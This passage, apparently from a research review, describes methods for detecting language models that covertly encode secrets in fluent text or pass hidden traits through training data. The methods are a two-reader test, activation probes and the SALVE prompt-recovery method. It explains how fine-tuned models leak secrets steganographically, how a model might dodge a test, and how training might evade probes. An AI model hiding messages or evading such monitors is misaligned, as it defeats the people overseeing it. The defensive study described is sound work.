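The test also depends on the receiver's cooperation. A suspect model could ignore the hidden content during the test, which would shrink its gain and close the gap. The researchers argue that this would be hard to do convincingly, because the model would have to perform about as well as a sentinel it has no information about. They leave more robust measurements to future work.

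The test can detect even a single hidden bit if that bit determines an outcome, whereas short messages are generally the hardest for statistical detectors to catch. It does not flag content that affects no decision, such as a watermark identifying the company that made the model.

### Looking inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* tests this on models that an attacker has fine-tuned to leak private data. When the prompt contains a four-letter secret, the model writes a fluent answer that encodes the secret.

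Statistical comparison is especially unreliable here because any fine-tuning changes a model's output. The paper also argues that a code need not change the output much more. In its example, the two most likely next tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Raising the second until it ties with the first produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.026, far less than ordinary fine-tuning does. The paper concludes that a model could hide 10 bits per token with this little divergence, but the example doesn't support that figure. Ten bits require 1,024 choices, and only one of them can be the second most likely token. If the other 1,022 shared the remaining probability equally, the paper's own formula would give a divergence of about 1.2, nearly fifty times as much. The argument is more convincing for one bit per token, the rate used in the experiments.

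The proposed alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts containing different secrets and recorded its activations as it wrote 32 tokens. They trained probes on 800 of the answers, tested them on the other 200, and did the same with each leaking model's base model. The comparison with the base model is necessary because the secret appears openly in the prompt, so any model's activations will contain some trace of it.

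One set of probes predicted the individual hidden bits. At the last layer, these probes were 95–100% accurate on most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% on the base models. But training them requires the code, and a defender who has the code could decode the answers directly. A second kind of probe is more useful because it doesn't require the code. It predicts the vectors the model uses to represent the letters of the secret, and in the main experiments it did better on every fine-tuned model than on its base model. Overall, the researchers report that probes detected the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the fine-tuned models.

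Two further experiments tested how robust this signal is. Models trained only to leak secrets became noticeably worse at standard tests, which might reveal the training without any probe. The researchers therefore made ordinary instructions a quarter of the training data, and most of the models regained much of their lost ability. The bit probes still reached at least 96% accuracy in 15 of 16 set-ups, and the second kind of probe again did better on the fine-tuned models than on the base model every time.

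In the other experiment, the researchers scrambled the hidden bits so that even the attacker could not recover the secret from the answers. The second kind of probe still found a stronger trace in the leaking models, except in Ministral-8B when all of its weights had been trained. The bit probes succeeded in only three of eight cases. Fine-tuning a model to leak can therefore leave a trace inside it even when nobody can recover the secret from its answers.

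However, the probes had a considerable advantage because the researchers knew what kind of secret to look for and presented it in the format that triggered the leak. A defender who didn't know the trigger might record only ordinary behaviour. Another limitation is that the reported comparisons are with base models. A copy fine-tuned on similar prompts for an innocent purpose would be a stricter control, since that training might also make the model represent the secret more clearly. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to design training that evades linear probes.

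### Putting a transmitted trait into words

With trait transmission, a developer would like to know what a data set will teach before training a student on it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* turns this into a search for a prompt. Suppose a teacher with system prompt $s^*$ wrote replies $y$ to requests $x$. A developer can give the original model any other system prompt $s$ and measure how poorly it predicts those replies. The average error is

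$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[H(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the randomness in the teacher's replies, which is the same for every $s$. The second term is zero when $s$ is the teacher's prompt and, under mild assumptions, positive for any other prompt. With unlimited data, the teacher's prompt therefore fits best, even if the replies are only numbers.

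Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the researchers built the SALVE method to find a good approximation. It first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them to predict the data, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It then instructs the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often gives a generic answer, so SALVE builds the prompt one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it tries 64 possible next sentences and keeps the four versions of the prompt that predict the data best.

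The researchers tested SALVE on numbers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One of the prompts it recovered described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". With the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the target animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the teachers' real prompts and 5% for Qwen's default prompt.

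An earlier method that also asks the model to describe trained vectors named the animal in 7 of 20 runs. Seven other methods never named it, though several of them found gibberish prompts that predicted the numbers better than the default prompt did. GPT-5.4-mini, which received examples of the data and the scores of earlier attempts, produced readable but generic prompts, such as one about solving number puzzles.

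SALVE also named the animal in data that had barely affected Llama students under the usual LoRA training. The students did acquire the preferences when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors, so the trait was present in the data. A positive result is therefore a warning about the data, but doesn't prove that a particular student will acquire the trait. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to prefer it.

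SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector rather than a prompt. In about a third of those runs, SALVE tested a prompt that named the animal but discarded it because another prompt fitted the data better. A short prompt may be unable to express everything that training on a data set would change.

The last test used 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. The researchers selected the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to be sycophantic and another 25,000 that best matched an instruction to be malicious. They ran SALVE three times on each selection with each of five models. A language model then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about the behaviour the data would teach. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess, while prompts from randomly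 chosen pairs almost never did.

Some runs failed badly. On the sycophantic data, one Llama prompt was just an offer of a film to the user, and one Qwen prompt was a request for short sentences and plenty of punctuation. Some successful prompts also contained invented details. One included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being very judgmental about carbohydrates. All the data sets were built to carry a trait, so it is unclear how well SALVE would work on ordinary training data with many weaker influences.

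### What each test needs

| Test | What the developer must have | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with innocent text | The suspect text and a reference sample | That the reference sample is innocent |
| Two readers | The suspect text, a reader that can decode it and a comparable trusted model | A task that the hidden content helps with, and the correct answers |
| Activation probes | The weights of the suspect model and its base model | What kind of secret the model leaks, and what triggers the leak |
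| Text optimisation | The training data and the original model's weights | Nothing about the trait, though a prompt must be able to describe it |

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can use probes if its base model is also available, but usually can't use text optimisation, because the training data is rarely published. A company that buys training data can use text optimisation to search for a transmitted trait before training, when it has no fine-tuned model to probe. The two-reader test doesn't require weights, as the experiments with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 show, but the tester must be able to give both models the same text and score their answers. A person who has only the text, with no reference sample and no idea what might be hidden in it, can't use any of the four tests. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* describes detection from a model's outputs alone as an open problem.
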